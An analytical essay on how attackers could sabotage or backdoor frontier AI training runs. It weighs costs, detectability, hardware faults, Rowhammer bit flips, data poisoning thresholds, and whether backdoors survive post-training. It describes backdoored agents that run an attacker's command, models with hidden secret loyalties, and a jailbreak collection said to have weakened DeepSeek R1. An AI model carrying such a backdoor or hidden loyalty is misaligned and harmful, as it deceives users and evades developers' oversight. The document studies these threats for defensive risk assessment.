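Five weeks of unnoticed damage is a severe case. With frequent checkpoints, a developer that notices the damage within a day has to repeat only about a day of training, which costs $4.8 million on the same cluster at $2 an hour. The week-long search for the cause costs seven times as much as the repeated training.

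The developer can also use idle chips for something else. Anthropic says it runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and that customers want more than it can supply. It could move some of the chips from a stopped run to serving customers, though investigators may need part of the cluster left as it was. Moving them would avoid most of the $34 million cost of the idle week.

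But the same shortage makes repeating the training more expensive than the price of renting the chips. Anthropic has already paid for most of its chips, or owes the money whether it uses them or not, so a failed run hardly changes its bill. Instead, it loses the other work the chips could have done. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving customers. At that rate, the $168 million of repeated computing could have brought in about $1.1 billion. This is an upper limit, because Anthropic can't count on selling that much more at the same price. If it rents extra chips at short notice to catch up, it pays more for them.

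Fixed payments make a delay harder for a developer to absorb. Anthropic has $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It would still owe most of that money if a model were late.

In a fast-moving field, however, a developer can recover some of the value of lost time. Epoch AI estimates the longest sensible training run by weighing the benefit of training longer against that of waiting for better methods and chips. A developer that must repeat five weeks of work can likewise use improvements its researchers have found in the meantime, if it is willing to change the training recipe partway through.

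Anthropic also chose to delay the initial training of a new advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The company presumably judged that the delay would cost less than the expected loss from theft, even though it told investors that stronger safeguards could hurt its competitive position. A planned delay costs less than one caused by sabotage, because no work has to be repeated and the chips are free for other tasks. Still, a leading developer can evidently bear a month's delay.

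### Whether a more valuable run is a better target

Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was $386 million, or about $45 million every six weeks. In the third quarter of 2026, it brought in nearly $8 billion every six weeks. A competitor that took the same small share of six weeks' sales would gain about 175 times as much as in 2024, and there is no reason to think that breaking into a cluster has become 175 times as expensive.

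The attacker gains only part of what the victim loses. In the worked example, the $202 million in wasted computing goes to no one. Suppose half of the $1.15 billion in missing sales goes to competitors, and the attacker gets half of that. If it earns 66 cents on each dollar of those sales, it makes about $190 million, a fifth of the victim's loss. The condition for a profitable attack should use this sum, before allowing for the chance of failure or discovery. The attacker also needs spare chips to serve its new customers. If it is as short of computing power as Anthropic, it can gain only by raising its prices.

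Sales also follow the capability index only loosely. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, scored 156. Anthropic's revenue still rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Many customers choose a model for one kind of work, and the model with the higher overall score may not be the better one for it. In September, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index, but Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of it on Epoch AI's index for software engineering. An attacker that pushed a rival down the overall ranking might therefore win few of its customers.

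If a model would have led for seven weeks but arrives six weeks late, it leads for only one, assuming the next competitor is on schedule. That could matter a great deal if a large customer is choosing a supplier in those weeks. Around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid by use and could mostly cut their spending quickly. Over a year or two, one late model matters much less, because the victim still has its research and staff, and its next model may take the lead again. A competitor that wanted to hold it back for longer would have to attack run after run and risk discovery each time.

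Investors may react more strongly than customers. At the top of the price range for its share sale, Anthropic would be worth about $1.02 trillion, so a 1% fall on news of a ruined training run would cost its shareholders $10 billion, more than ten times the loss in the worked example. A competitor would gain little of that money. The competitor's own shares might fall too, if investors concluded that its clusters were just as easy to attack. A state may value the delay for strategic reasons unrelated to sales or share prices.

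## How much accuracy can be lost before the developer notices

The six-week delay in the worked example assumed that the developer trained for five weeks before noticing the damage. An attacker could stay hidden that long only if the damage looked like something else. It could pass for an ordinary breakdown, which large training runs often have, or for a disappointing result, since nobody knows beforehand exactly how good a new model will be.

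### How often large runs fail on their own

Meta's 2024 Llama 3 training run used 16,384 chips and stopped unexpectedly about every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Failures of the chips and the links between them caused 30% of all interruptions, and failures of the chips' memory caused another 17%. The cluster still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training because it recovered automatically.

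*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total if each server holds eight chips. The Llama 3 rate works out to 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers, so the later job's rate was about 40% lower, but its larger cluster still stopped slightly more often. The later job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

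These figures imply a limit on what an attacker can gain by causing extra interruptions. Suppose an attacker raises the number of interruptions by a tenth, which the engineers might put down to bad luck, and each lasts as long as an ordinary one. The Meta job lost at most 5% of its time to ordinary interruptions, so a ten-week run would lose at most about eight more hours. To delay the run by weeks this way, an attacker would have to cause so many interruptions that nobody could mistake them for normal.

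ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, recorded 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in three months, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Implicit failures, in which the system gets slower or worse without reporting a fault, made up about one in seven. ByteDance's system removes suspicious machines quickly instead of searching for the exact cause, because a long search can leave thousands of chips idle. But a developer that replaces a machine without finding the cause may never learn whether someone had tampered with it.

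### Wrong results that raise no error

Silent data corruption is a better disguise for an attack on accuracy, because it changes the calculation without stopping it. Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices, which would mean about 100 faulty chips in a cluster of 100,000. Whether such a chip gives a wrong answer depends on the numbers it processes, its voltage, its temperature and its age. A chip may pass every check for months and then begin to fail.

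Meta attributed six of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions to silent corruption, and Google estimated that such corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Six is a small share, but it includes only the cases that somebody identified.

In the 32,000-chip job, engineers traced 37 interruptions to numerical errors or silent corruption on seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. A broken chip tends to keep failing, which helps engineers find it, but a saboteur can stop once an investigation begins.

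The developer can't identify the cause from the symptoms either. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) includes loss spikes, runs that fail to converge and subtle drops in performance among the common problems in large runs. Most of these come from the model's design, the data or the training settings, but faulty hardware can also cause them.

The size of a loss spike is also a poor guide to how much harm a fault has done. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu et al., 2026) deliberately corrupted calculations during the training of two small language models, with 124 million and 135 million weights, and compared the loss with that of undisturbed runs, both at its worst and at the end. Many faults in the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, caused a large jump that faded as later, clean updates corrected the weights. Faults in the numbers that determine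 how much each token influences another caused only a small jump but left the largest lasting damage. The model converts these numbers into proportions between 0 and 1, which hides the size of the error, but the model still draws on the wrong tokens. A monitor that checks only for spikes would miss some of the most harmful faults.

Xia and colleagues also repeated the training without faults to see how much the loss varies naturally. For the model with 135 million weights, the final losses of these clean runs differed by less than 0.0005, but at a single step during training the difference reached 0.009. A developer with a clean run for comparison can therefore detect much smaller damage at the end of a run than in the middle, but the developer of a leading model usually has only one run.

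### How small a loss a test can reveal

Developers also give their models tests with known answers. If a model has a true accuracy of p and answers N independent questions, chance typically moves its score by about

√(p × (1 − p) / N)

The table applies this to models that answer about 80% of questions correctly. Its last column shows the score difference that two equally good models would exceed by chance in only one comparison out of 20.

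| Questions in the test | Typical error in one score | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 points | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 3.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 100,000 | 0.13 points | 0.35 points |

A loss of one percentage point is easy to miss on a test with 1,000 questions but can be measured with a few tens of thousands. Smaller losses can be detected if the two models being compared answer the same questions, as they normally do. A large developer can run as many tests as it likes, so it can measure even a small loss.

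It is harder for the developer to know what the score should have been. If an attacker damages the model halfway through training, the developer can compare it with an earlier checkpoint. But if the data was damaged from the start, every checkpoint is affected, and the scores may still rise throughout the run, though less than they would have. The developer then has only the previous model or a forecast from smaller runs for comparison, and can't tell from either exactly how well a new training recipe should perform.

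A loss large enough to matter commercially may still be within the uncertainty of the test results. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress was smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. A developer has far more test results on its own models than Epoch AI does, but it may still be unable to tell minor sabotage from a slightly disappointing training recipe.

### Why changes within normal variation got through

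In the 2019 experiments by Baruch and colleagues, corrupting a fifth of the machines cut a small image model's accuracy by 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The defences of the time were supposed to prevent this. They assumed that honest machines send similar values, because they all train on samples of the same data, and that an attacker has to send very different values to do harm. One defence, the trimmed mean, discarded the values furthest from the middle for each weight. Another, Krum, used only the results of the machine whose values were closest to those of its neighbours. A third, Bulyan, combined the two.

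Baruch and colleagues kept their changes within the honest machines' normal spread, so the defences had no outliers to remove. Small changes can do harm if they all point the same way. Suppose 40 honest machines and 10 corrupt ones each send a value that is typically wrong by 1. The honest errors point in different directions and mostly cancel, so they typically shift the average of all 50 values by about 0.13. If the corrupt machines all err in the same direction, they shift it by 0.2. Over 100 steps, the corrupt shifts add up to 20, while the honest ones, which keep changing direction, typically add up to about 1.3.

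Krum is also weak when a model has very many weights, because even the best honest machine is then far from the average on a few of them. A corrupt result that is slightly wrong everywhere can be closer to the others overall, in which case Krum chooses it. The attacker can estimate the normal spread of results well enough from the corrupt machines' own data, without seeing the honest machines' data.

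Baruch and colleagues describe their attack as undetected because the defences miss it. But the server in their set-up tests the model after every round, so anyone reading the scores would see that accuracy had collapsed, though it would be hard to find out which machines were responsible. The attack also requires control of a fifth of the machines. In a 100,000-chip cluster that is 20,000 chips, and an attacker who controlled that many could probably change the software on the whole cluster.

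### Damage through data and software

In later experiments, the attacker needed access to the data instead of the machines. *Trainwreck* (Zahálka, 2023) studied an attacker who can replace a developer's stored training images with altered copies. The changes are too slight to notice easily, but they cause a model trained on the copies to confuse similar kinds of image. The number of images of each kind stays the same. The attack worked on several types of image model, up to a large vision transformer, and the attacker didn't need to know which type the developer would use.

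Zahálka measures the total harm as

harm = loss of accuracy × time until the attack ends

By this measure, a loss of 20 points that lasts two days scores 40, and a loss of 2 points that lasts 60 days scores 120. A larger loss makes early discovery more likely, so Zahálka designed the attack to let the attacker choose how much of the data to damage. With moderate damage, the model would perform too poorly to use but well enough for its developer to blame a mistake in training. The developer would see normal-looking images and disappointing test scores. It could find the cause by comparing the images with digital fingerprints of the originals, if it had kept any.

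The formula gives every lost point of accuracy the same value, which suits a model already in use. But a developer that tests a new model before release would probably hold back one that is 20 points too weak, so the attack would cause a delay. A model that is 2 points too weak may be released, and the attacker would then have a slightly weaker rival for months.

An attacker with access to data preparation may not have to change the data. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) changed only the order in which a small network saw 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. The network used ReLU, a function that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A unit that receives only negative numbers always outputs zero and stops learning. The researchers chose up to 100 pictures likely to push units into this state and placed them first.

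After five passes through the data, accuracy was 95.04% instead of 95.93%, a loss of 0.89 percentage points. A developer who checked the pictures and labels would find nothing wrong, since none of them had changed. But the evidence for such a small effect is weak. Moving 20 pictures lowered accuracy by 0.54 points and moving 50 lowered it by only 0.26, although the larger change should do more harm. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance may explain part of the loss.

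Adding artificial pictures did much more damage. With 200 extra pictures, all labelled as the same digit, most versions ended at 86% to 88% accuracy, about 8 to 10 points below the clean model. The extra pictures made up only 0.33% of the data, and the attack worked even though the developer shuffled the data. But pictures labelled as a nine left almost no lasting loss, and a mixture of 2,000 pictures covering all ten digits lowered accuracy only at first. An attacker who wanted a particular loss couldn't have predicted these results from the number of pictures. Most large language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so this weakness may not carry over to them.

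Attackers can also interfere with training through third-party software that developers install. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious add-on to training software, used mainly to insert backdoors and steal training settings, with sabotage of learning as a side test. The add-on needed only ordinary user rights, and five malware scanners didn't flag it. An attack by this route could be hard to notice, but the side test is too small to show how much accuracy a large model would lose.

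### One flipped bit

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) cut an image model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in a graphics chip's memory. They used Rowhammer, an attack that reads one row of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there.

One bit can have such a large effect because some of the bits that store a number, called the exponent, set its scale. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. That weight then overwhelms the values around it. All five image models that Lin and colleagues tested fell below 1% accuracy.

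The demonstration has several limits. The models had finished training, so there was no further training to correct the damaged weight. The attacker had to run a program on the same chip as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers share a chip but is less likely on a developer's own cluster. Error correction was off. The chip, an Nvidia RTX A6000, uses GDDR6, a type of memory found in workstation cards, while Llama 3's H100 chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on an A100, an older HBM chip, though they mention laboratory tests in which earlier HBM was vulnerable.

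A bit flip that makes a model get nearly every answer wrong is easy to notice. In the middle of a training run, it would probably raise the loss at once, and the engineers could go back to a checkpoint. Flipping a less important bit would be harder to detect but would also do less harm.

### What error-correcting memory can and can't do

Lin and colleagues recommend error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with the data. The version on these workstation cards can repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two, but it may miss three or repair them wrongly. On the A6000, it uses 3 of the 48 gigabytes of memory (6.25%) and slows finished models by up to 10%. Both figures are for one workstation card, and the overhead on a training cluster could differ. The H100 has error correction built into its memory chips, which probably hides single flips.

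Other researchers extended the attack in 2026. Most of the 25 GDDR6 cards they tested were vulnerable, but they couldn't compromise newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7 memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) describes an attack that gives the intruder full control of the computer and, in one demonstration, silently reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to zero.

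Error correction could still stop these attacks, because they caused few flips and rarely two in the same block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of card, compared with 16 in the original attack. These included 387 cases of two flips in one block, which error correction would detect but couldn't repair, and 2 cases of three flips, which it would miss.

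With error correction on, an attacker is therefore much more likely to cause a crash than a hidden error. On the A6000, the attack caused an unrepairable error about once an hour, and each one disabled the card until it was reset. A developer would notice a card that failed this often, especially since recovery in a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes.

More seriously, the GPUThor attack could also take control of the computer while error correction was on. An intruder who controls a server can change the data, the code or the weights directly, and so doesn't need to flip bits in the hope of hitting an important weight.

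Error-correcting memory protects only stored data. If a chip calculates a wrong result and saves it, the memory preserves the wrong result. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a chip's circuits and found that most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit. A cluster with good memory protection can therefore still suffer silent corruption, and an attacker who changes the calculation also gets past that protection.

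### Does unpredictable training hide sabotage?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that sabotage can stay hidden because training runs never repeat exactly and their outcomes are hard to predict even without faults, "providing cover to many cyberattacks". Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), proposes how states could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. Its examples include hackers who quietly degrade the training so that the finished model is mediocre, and attacks that make chips fail more often.

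Banerjee and Aarne are more confident that a developer would notice, because they expect test scores to expose a weaker model and saved checkpoints to expose crude tampering with the weights. Setting weights to zero, for example, also leaves an unusual number of zeros that the developer could spot.

Each view fits certain kinds of loss, depending on what the developer has for comparison.

| Kind of loss | What the developer can compare it with | Would the developer notice? |
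|---|---|---|
| A sudden, large drop during training | Earlier checkpoints and their recorded loss | Yes, probably within hours or days |
| A large loss from the first day | The previous model and forecasts from smaller runs | Yes, though perhaps not the cause |
| A loss of one or two points from the first day | A clean repeat of the run, which it can't afford | Probably not |
| A loss in one narrow skill | A test of that skill | Only if it runs such a test |
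| More breakdowns or slower machines | Its usual failure rate | Yes for a large increase, probably not for a small one |

Banerjee and Aarne are right about the large losses. But their argument from checkpoints applies to tampering with the weights, and they consider poisoned data the more likely route. If the data was poisoned from the start, the developer has no clean checkpoint and can detect the poisoning only through test scores.

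Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more convincing about small drops in accuracy, but they combine the variation between runs with uncertainty about what a new recipe should achieve. The variation seems to hide very little. The clean runs that Xia and colleagues compared ended with almost the same loss, although they differed more at individual steps. Developers can also make training easier to repeat. Meta's system guarantees that a given step uses the same data every time, which helps engineers replay a suspicious stretch and see whether the problem returns. Uncertainty about a new recipe gives a saboteur better cover, and replaying a few steps doesn't remove it.

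This uncertainty also makes the attack harder to plan. The loss has to be large enough to matter but small enough to pass for an ordinary disappointment. But the attacker doesn't know how good the undamaged model would have been either, and usually can't rehearse on a run of the same size. The handwritten-digit experiment shows how far off the attacker's estimate could be, since the same number of added pictures lowered accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points.

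A developer that notices a loss of accuracy may still take a long time to find the cause. If poisoned data made the model worse and the engineers restart the run with the same data, they will get another bad model. An attack that was obvious from the test scores could therefore delay the developer by more than five weeks.

### From small models to the largest runs

None of these sabotage experiments involved a leading language model. The K2 flagship is roughly 2,800 times the size of the larger model in which Xia and colleagues traced lasting damage. The other experiments used image models, some of them tiny, and the most dramatic result came from models that had finished training.

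The losses could be smaller at full scale. Large runs usually cap the size of each gradient, and they use so much data that an attacker may struggle to supply a significant share of it. If the effect depends on that share, matching the 0.33% in the digit experiment would take about 50 billion of the K2 flagship's 15.1 trillion tokens. If a fixed number of examples is enough, however, a larger dataset offers less protection.

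The damage is probably harder to notice at full scale. Li and colleagues could detect a loss of less than one point because they could also train the same small network without the attack. The developer of a leading model has no such comparison, and its cluster may have thousands of ordinary faults that could explain a slightly weaker result.

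## Why a backdoor can be worth more than a weaker rival

A model with a backdoor can work as well as one without, so an attacker who plants a backdoor, unlike a saboteur, has no loss of accuracy to hide. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained small language models with and without backdoors. The largest, with 4 billion weights, averaged 58.5% on standard tests with a backdoor and 58.3% without one. A developer who looked only at those scores would have no reason to look for a backdoor.

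Sabotage also pays only once, and only through the rival's loss. In the worked example, the competitor made about $190 million from a six-week delay, and it would have had to attack again to make more. A backdoor stays in the model for as long as people use it, and the attacker can use it against many of them. Its value is roughly

number of targets that use the model × chance that the backdoor works on each × value of one success

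Suppose an intelligence service wants to get into 500 organisations and normally spends $500,000 on each break-in. If 40% of them use the compromised model and the backdoor works in a quarter of those, the service gets into 50 organisations and saves $25 million. If the developer then attracts enough new users, without the service's help, to raise that 40% to 80%, the saving doubles.

Even the larger saving is well below $190 million, so a backdoor isn't always worth more than sabotage. But the intelligence service would earn nothing from a delay in the rival's sales, and it may have no other way into some of the 50 organisations.

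A developer that discovers the backdoor can end all this access at once by withdrawing the model everywhere, whereas an attacker who loses one ordinary break-in may keep the others. If each use carries a 1% risk of exposure, the chance that the backdoor survives 50 uses is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. After 200 uses it is 13%. An attacker would therefore save the backdoor for the targets it values most. The attacker also has limited time, because developers replace their models often. However, a compromised model that writes training text for its successor might pass the backdoor on.

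### Models that write code or work for governments

A chatbot with a backdoor can mislead its reader, but an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, can do much more because it already has permission to act. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted made an agent run the attacker's command on the user's machine. After the model's release, the attacker could change what the command did without modifying the model again, so the same backdoor could be used first for spying and later for destruction.

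Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a popular coding model so that it adds subtle security flaws to American software, rarely enough that they look like ordinary mistakes. When the developer discovers the backdoor nine months later, nobody can tell which code written in those months is safe.

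The scenario shows why a coding model is an attractive target, since one successful attack replaces thousands of separate ones. But it leaves out that the attacker would still have to find the flaws in each company's software, much of which is private.

Governments are attractive targets because of the information they hold and the decisions they make. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Those figures cover many products, so no single backdoor would reach all of that use, but an attacker interested in one ministry needs to backdoor only the model that ministry uses.

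### From political bias to secret loyalty

The three grades of subversion that Banerjee and Aarne distinguish would suit different attackers.

| Kind of subversion | How easily the developer could find it | Likely beneficiary | Evidence that it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological bias | Fairly easily, by asking many political questions | A government or political movement | Researchers have produced it with small amounts of poisoned data |
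| Backdoor with a trigger | With difficulty, because ordinary tests don't set it off | An intelligence service | Researchers have planted backdoors in small and medium-sized models |
| Lasting loyalty to an attacker | With great difficulty, if the model can hide its aims | A state, or someone powerful inside the developer | None for the full version, which is a forecast |

Bias is easier to find than to remove. A developer can't easily trace it to particular examples among trillions of tokens, and post-training may suppress the obvious cases but leave subtler ones. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so even a measured bias may not be recognized as sabotage.

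A secret loyalty may not require a new method of attack. Banerjee and Aarne think the same kind of poisoned data could produce a simple backdoor in today's models and a scheming agent in a more capable model, because the result depends on what the model can do. They don't know whether an outsider could instil such a loyalty through pre-training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a research model with a limited secret loyalty. It favoured one politician under certain conditions and otherwise behaved normally, which makes it closer to a backdoored model than to one that plans on someone's behalf.

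### How much poisoned text an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of all training data, commonly 0.1%. For the K2 flagship, that would be about 15 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could get past a developer's filters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share matters. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training run.

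The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but it didn't work with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The models had seen very different amounts of clean text, but this didn't weaken the effect.

Souly and colleagues implanted a very simple behaviour, in which the model produced gibberish when the trigger appeared. They chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. An attacker would have little use for it beyond making a product look broken. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore warns against concluding that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. The K2 flagship also has about 29 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment.

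A more useful backdoor seems to need more poisoned text. To make their 4-billion-weight agent run an attacker's command, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens. That is 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack worked only occasionally. A similar amount reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

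Hu and colleagues used the same amount of training text at every model size, so their results don't show whether this kind of backdoor depends on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the training text. For a model like the K2 flagship, an attacker would need the same 100 million poisoned tokens if the number matters, but 15 billion if the share matters.

*SilentCall* (2026) found that the number of poisoned examples matters when an attacker poisons fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. In 161 training runs of a 4-billion-weight model, a backdoor that made an agent take a hidden action never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. It became common from about 1,000. Near that threshold, whether the backdoor took hold was a matter of chance, and neither the attacker nor the developer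 could tell from the training loss whether it had.

### Whether larger models are easier to corrupt

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, each on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of which were poisoned. Larger models learned more readily than smaller ones to comply with harmful requests and to show hostility to one politician.

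The result was weaker for backdoors, where the poisoned examples taught the model to write insecure code under a set condition. Larger models again learned somewhat more, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 after the last round of training). It became significant in most rounds when Bowen and colleagues left out one family of models, Gemma 2, which showed the opposite trend on the other tasks. Dropping a family after seeing its results is a weak basis for a general rule. The team also tested no share of poisoned examples below 0.5%, which is far more than an outsider could expect to place in a large training set.

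Banerjee and Aarne cite both papers for the claim that models become easier to backdoor as they grow. Souly and colleagues showed the narrower result that the number of documents an attacker needs doesn't rise with model size. Later experiments by Hu and colleagues better support the stronger claim. With the same poisoned data, their attack succeeded on 13% of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion. All three models are very small by current standards.

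An attacker who can also compromise the training software needs much less poisoned data. In the *(A)iSpy* experiments, Rahaman and colleagues used a malicious add-on to strengthen the effect of poisoned images, raising the success rate of weak backdoor attacks from near zero to 100%. A single poisoned image was enough for a success rate above 97% on three standard image collections. The attack needs both a compromised add-on inside the developer's system and an outside partner who supplies the image, so it would be harder to arrange than either part alone. The results for image classifiers also may not carry over to large language models. But if one poisoned item is enough, an attack could still succeed against a filter that removes 99% of poisoned data.

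### Whether the backdoor survives later training

A backdoor that enters during pre-training has to survive post-training to reach users. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would. When they kept training one model on clean text, a different backdoor, which made the model switch languages, slowly weakened.

Hu and colleagues put their models through three stages of clean post-training. The backdoor hardly showed after pre-training, because the models hadn't yet learned to act as agents. It appeared once fine-tuning taught them how, and the two later stages left it almost unchanged. After all three stages, the 4-billion-weight model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another.

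Those numbers would be lower for a single try. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7% over 32 tries would mean about 8% per try, and 10.5% would mean about 0.35%. The 32-try figures are often the relevant ones for an attacker, because a widely used agent will encounter the trigger many times.

In other experiments, post-training removed most of the backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) started with coding models that an attacker had compromised. The developer then fine-tuned them on clean examples and trained them further with reinforcement learning.

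| Model size | Attack success at the start | After fine-tuning | After training by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the changes in the last column are one case each. Most of the drop in the backdoor's success rate came from fine-tuning, and almost none came from the final stage. When the attacker had prepared the 7-billion-weight model for the developer's training, the backdoor still worked 76% of the time after the final stage. This kind of attack threatens only companies that build on someone else's model, as the coding company Cursor did when it based its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

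An intruder could also add a backdoor after all training is over. Microsoft researchers planted one in a finished model by changing fewer than ten of its neurons, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The model behaved normally in standard safety tests. Such a small change may barely affect the loss, which weakens Banerjee and Aarne's argument that tampering with weights is a minor threat because it raises the loss. The attacker does need a way to alter the stored weights, such as a compromised account or storage system.

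Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, who thinks the warning deserves preparation but says the "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

### Did one person backdoor DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne also say that such attacks have already happened. In their account, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, by placing malicious text in public code repositories. If this were well documented, it would be stronger evidence than any of the laboratory experiments, because it would show one person corrupting a leading model from outside.

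The claim comes from *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025). Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, for more than 25 models. The post reports that DeepSeek's R1 dropped its restrictions when a user asked it to look up Pliny's work and imitate it, even though the model had no internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the collection.

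That is possible, but the post doesn't show it. R1 could have learned about Pliny from news articles or forum discussions, or the same request might have worked with an invented name. The post reports no test with an invented name, though one would have been easy to run. It also includes no training data or statement from DeepSeek. The item it labels "Confirmation" is an earlier social media post by Figueroa himself. No independent confirmation appears to be public.

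Even if DeepSeek did train on the collection, the post contains no evidence that Pliny published it to corrupt a future model. A jailbreak also helps whoever types it, unlike the backdoors in the experiments, which an attacker uses against someone else. The case does make it plausible that public text can weaken a model's safety rules by accident.

### What a rival company could do with a backdoor

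A company has little direct use for a backdoor in a competitor's model. It could read the files of the competitor's customers, but it couldn't openly use the secrets it stole. The legal risk is also high. In the United States, Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to rely on the Economic Espionage Act where a foreign government is involved and on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in most other cases. To their knowledge, no court has decided whether the second law covers employees who corrupt a model through access their employer gave them.

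The attacker could gain more from the scandal when the backdoor is discovered than from the delay, because customers who pay by use can leave quickly. In the six-week example, the developer lost $1.15 billion in sales, and 25% of that went to the attacker. The $1.15 billion is about 7% of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. If the attacker again captured 25% of the lost sales, a scandal that cost Anthropic 7% of one quarter's sales would be worth as much to the attacker as the delay. Customers who learn that their coding model had a backdoor might well stay away for more than three months.

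Customers can lose trust without proof of an attack, and a company choosing a supplier may decide before anyone establishes whether a flaw was deliberate. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that R1 wrote secure code for one task but seriously flawed code when the request also said that the customer was in Tibet. That doesn't show that anyone intended the difference. A reader who examined data from a related test by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong concluded that DeepSeek's code was often insecure without any political context.

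But a competitor that plants a backdoor to cause a scandal gains nothing until someone finds it, and the discovery starts an investigation. If the competitor tips off a journalist to speed up the discovery, it leaves another trace. The chance of identification, q in the condition for a profitable attack, therefore rises just as the gain arrives. Customers might also start to doubt the attacker's own models.

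A competitor can look for weaknesses in a rival's public model and publish any it finds without breaking into anything. This costs far less than planting a backdoor, and the weaknesses are real, so a backdoor looks like a poor investment for an established company.

### Why an intelligence service would see it differently

An intelligence service can use a backdoor in ways a company can't, because it already has people who turn access to a computer into useful information, and its own government won't prosecute them for doing so abroad. It also doesn't have to sell anything or explain where its knowledge came from. Discovery would damage diplomatic relations and might provoke retaliation, but the service can try to deny responsibility.

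Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers on the integrity of AI models, but think they are unlikely to invest heavily in sabotage at current levels of capability, because AI isn't yet essential to developing weapons. A backdoor is useful sooner, since it needs only a model already used by people of interest to the state. If the first attempt doesn't survive filtering or post-training, the state can try again with the next model, and the failure may go unnoticed.

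An intelligence service wants the model it has backdoored to be the best on the market, because each new customer may be another target. A competitor, by contrast, wants the rival's model to arrive late or disappoint its users. An attacker that both weakened a model and planted a backdoor in it would drive away the people it hoped to reach.

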